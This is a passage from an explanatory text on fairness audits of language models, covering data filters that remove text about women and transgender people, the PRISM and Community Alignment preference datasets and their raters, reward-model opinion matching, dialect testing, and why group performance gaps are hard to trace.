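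Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the filters for harmful text remove women at higher rates than men, but these filters remove so little that women's share barely falls. The quality filters have a larger effect, and they raise women's share. The losses from the harm filters may still matter for particular people. Among Western women, for example, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor. The method covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it gives little evidence about how the filters treat text about anyone else.

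A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at gender and nationality terms as well as names. Among sentences that at least one of its four filters flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often filters remove mentions of transgender people from the web as a whole.

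The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The rate for ordinary web text could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The result is still good evidence that the filters remove harmless text, such as medical advice about warts.

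### PRISM and its raters

With preference data, the raters are the people whose inclusion matters most. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare or score a model's answers. Developers use the ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike a way of speaking or a political opinion, the language model can learn to avoid it.

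Human preference data often comes from a narrow pool of raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from very few people, sometimes the developer's own staff. In one pool, 89.1% of the annotators were male and the median age was 26.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to do better in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online paid research platform. Participants first answered a survey about themselves, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The conversation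 then continued with the best-rated model. The published dataset links every rating to an anonymised profile and includes a data statement.

Samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States matched census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, apart from some skew. These two Western countries supplied about 40% of the raters. For other countries, Kirk and colleagues set quotas so that each world region had a similar number of participants. All the participants spoke English, and the team acknowledges that the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), which compared eight datasets, reports that 68.5% of PRISM's raters were white, compared with about 20% in two of the others. Most of the eight had close to equal numbers of men and women, so balancing raters by sex is apparently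 much easier than balancing them by ethnicity.

The choice of raters changed which models ranked highest. Compared with the overall ranking, one model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked it. When only white people chose, the result for the whole population was at least as good as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. Their loss didn't show up in the population average, just as group C's didn't show up in the hospital's overall accuracy. When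 up to four models competed, even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

### Newer preference data

Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has about 15,000 participants from only five countries. It is better suited than PRISM to comparing groups, because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. About two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

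Its makers also deliberately generated varied answers for people to choose between. Language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, so raters with different values may have nothing to disagree about. An audit that only counted raters would not show whether the answers gave them a real choice.

A diverse pool of participants may matter less for some questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better of two actions in described situations, and their choices were consistent across demographic groups. PRISM participants discussed controversial subjects, on which people are more likely to disagree.

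Ratings can also be unreliable, whoever gives them. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who cleans ratings this way should check whether the filter removes more people from some groups than others, as the hospital's rule about blood tests did.

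### Whose opinions reward models match

An auditor can also examine the reward model instead of the raters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven publicly available reward models the questions from American opinion surveys and recorded the reward for each possible answer. The rewards r are converted into shares that add up to 1:

share of answer i = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

If three answers ranging from "agree" to "disagree" received rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these shares with how a group of people had answered:

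match = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

For ordered answers, the distance measures how far one set of shares would have to move along the scale to become the other. If 30% of a group agreed, 40% were neutral and 30% disagreed, the match on this question would be 0.71.

How well the models matched people overall depended mainly on the model, with scores for all respondents ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions drawn from PRISM. But the models largely matched the same groups better. Their rankings of 60 groups in the American surveys had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. The rankings were strongly correlated for income and political party, weakly correlated for ethnicity (0.30), and almost uncorrelated for citizenship (0.05). These results are only indirect evidence of how a finished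 chatbot will behave, because a reward model may score a bare survey answer differently from a chatbot's full reply.

Averages across kinds of bias can mislead too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models scored text higher when it contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also when it matched stereotypes about gender and profession. These biases roughly cancelled out, so the overall bias score was near zero.

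### Testing a language model on each group

Auditors can still measure group-level performance without seeing any training data. For example, if the hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, it could write 400 questions in group A's main language, have native speakers translate them into group C's, and compare the chatbot's share of correct answers in each language. Using the same questions for both groups removes one source of difference, although a poor translation could create another.

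Testing by dialect works similarly. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes two earlier audits. In one, researchers gave models pairs of tweets in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. The models associated the African American English versions with less prestigious jobs and more crime. In the other, native speakers judged model replies to text in several varieties of English and found more stereotyping and condescension towards minority dialects. The paper lists reliance on existing text as a limitation, and people may well write to a chatbot differently from how they tweet.

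For many requests, no single answer is correct, so auditors compare how satisfied different users are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents a method for doing this with representative samples of raters.

### Why a gap is hard to trace

If the chatbot answers 92% of the questions correctly in A's language and 74% in C's, the gap could have several causes. The web may contain little text in C's language. A language filter may have discarded pages that mixed it with another language, or a quality filter may have removed too much text. The raters may not have spoken C's language. Even a well-trained model could score poorly if a *guardrail*, a separate program that blocks unsafe messages, wrongly blocked some of its answers. All three guardrails that Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, so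 text about one group can be filtered out before training or blocked after it.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to train models that differ at only one stage. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite one such experiment, in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Repeating it for every filter, language and set of raters would be far too expensive. Measuring latent separation would avoid the retraining, but web text seldom has the group labels that this method needs.

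Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on commercial models. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open collections designed to imitate commercial ones. Lucy and colleagues had open data but tested each filter separately, while developers apply several in succession, and the order may change the result. An outside auditor can show that the chatbot works badly for C's speakers, and perhaps that a commonly used filter removes much of their text, but only the developer can test whether that filter caused the gap.
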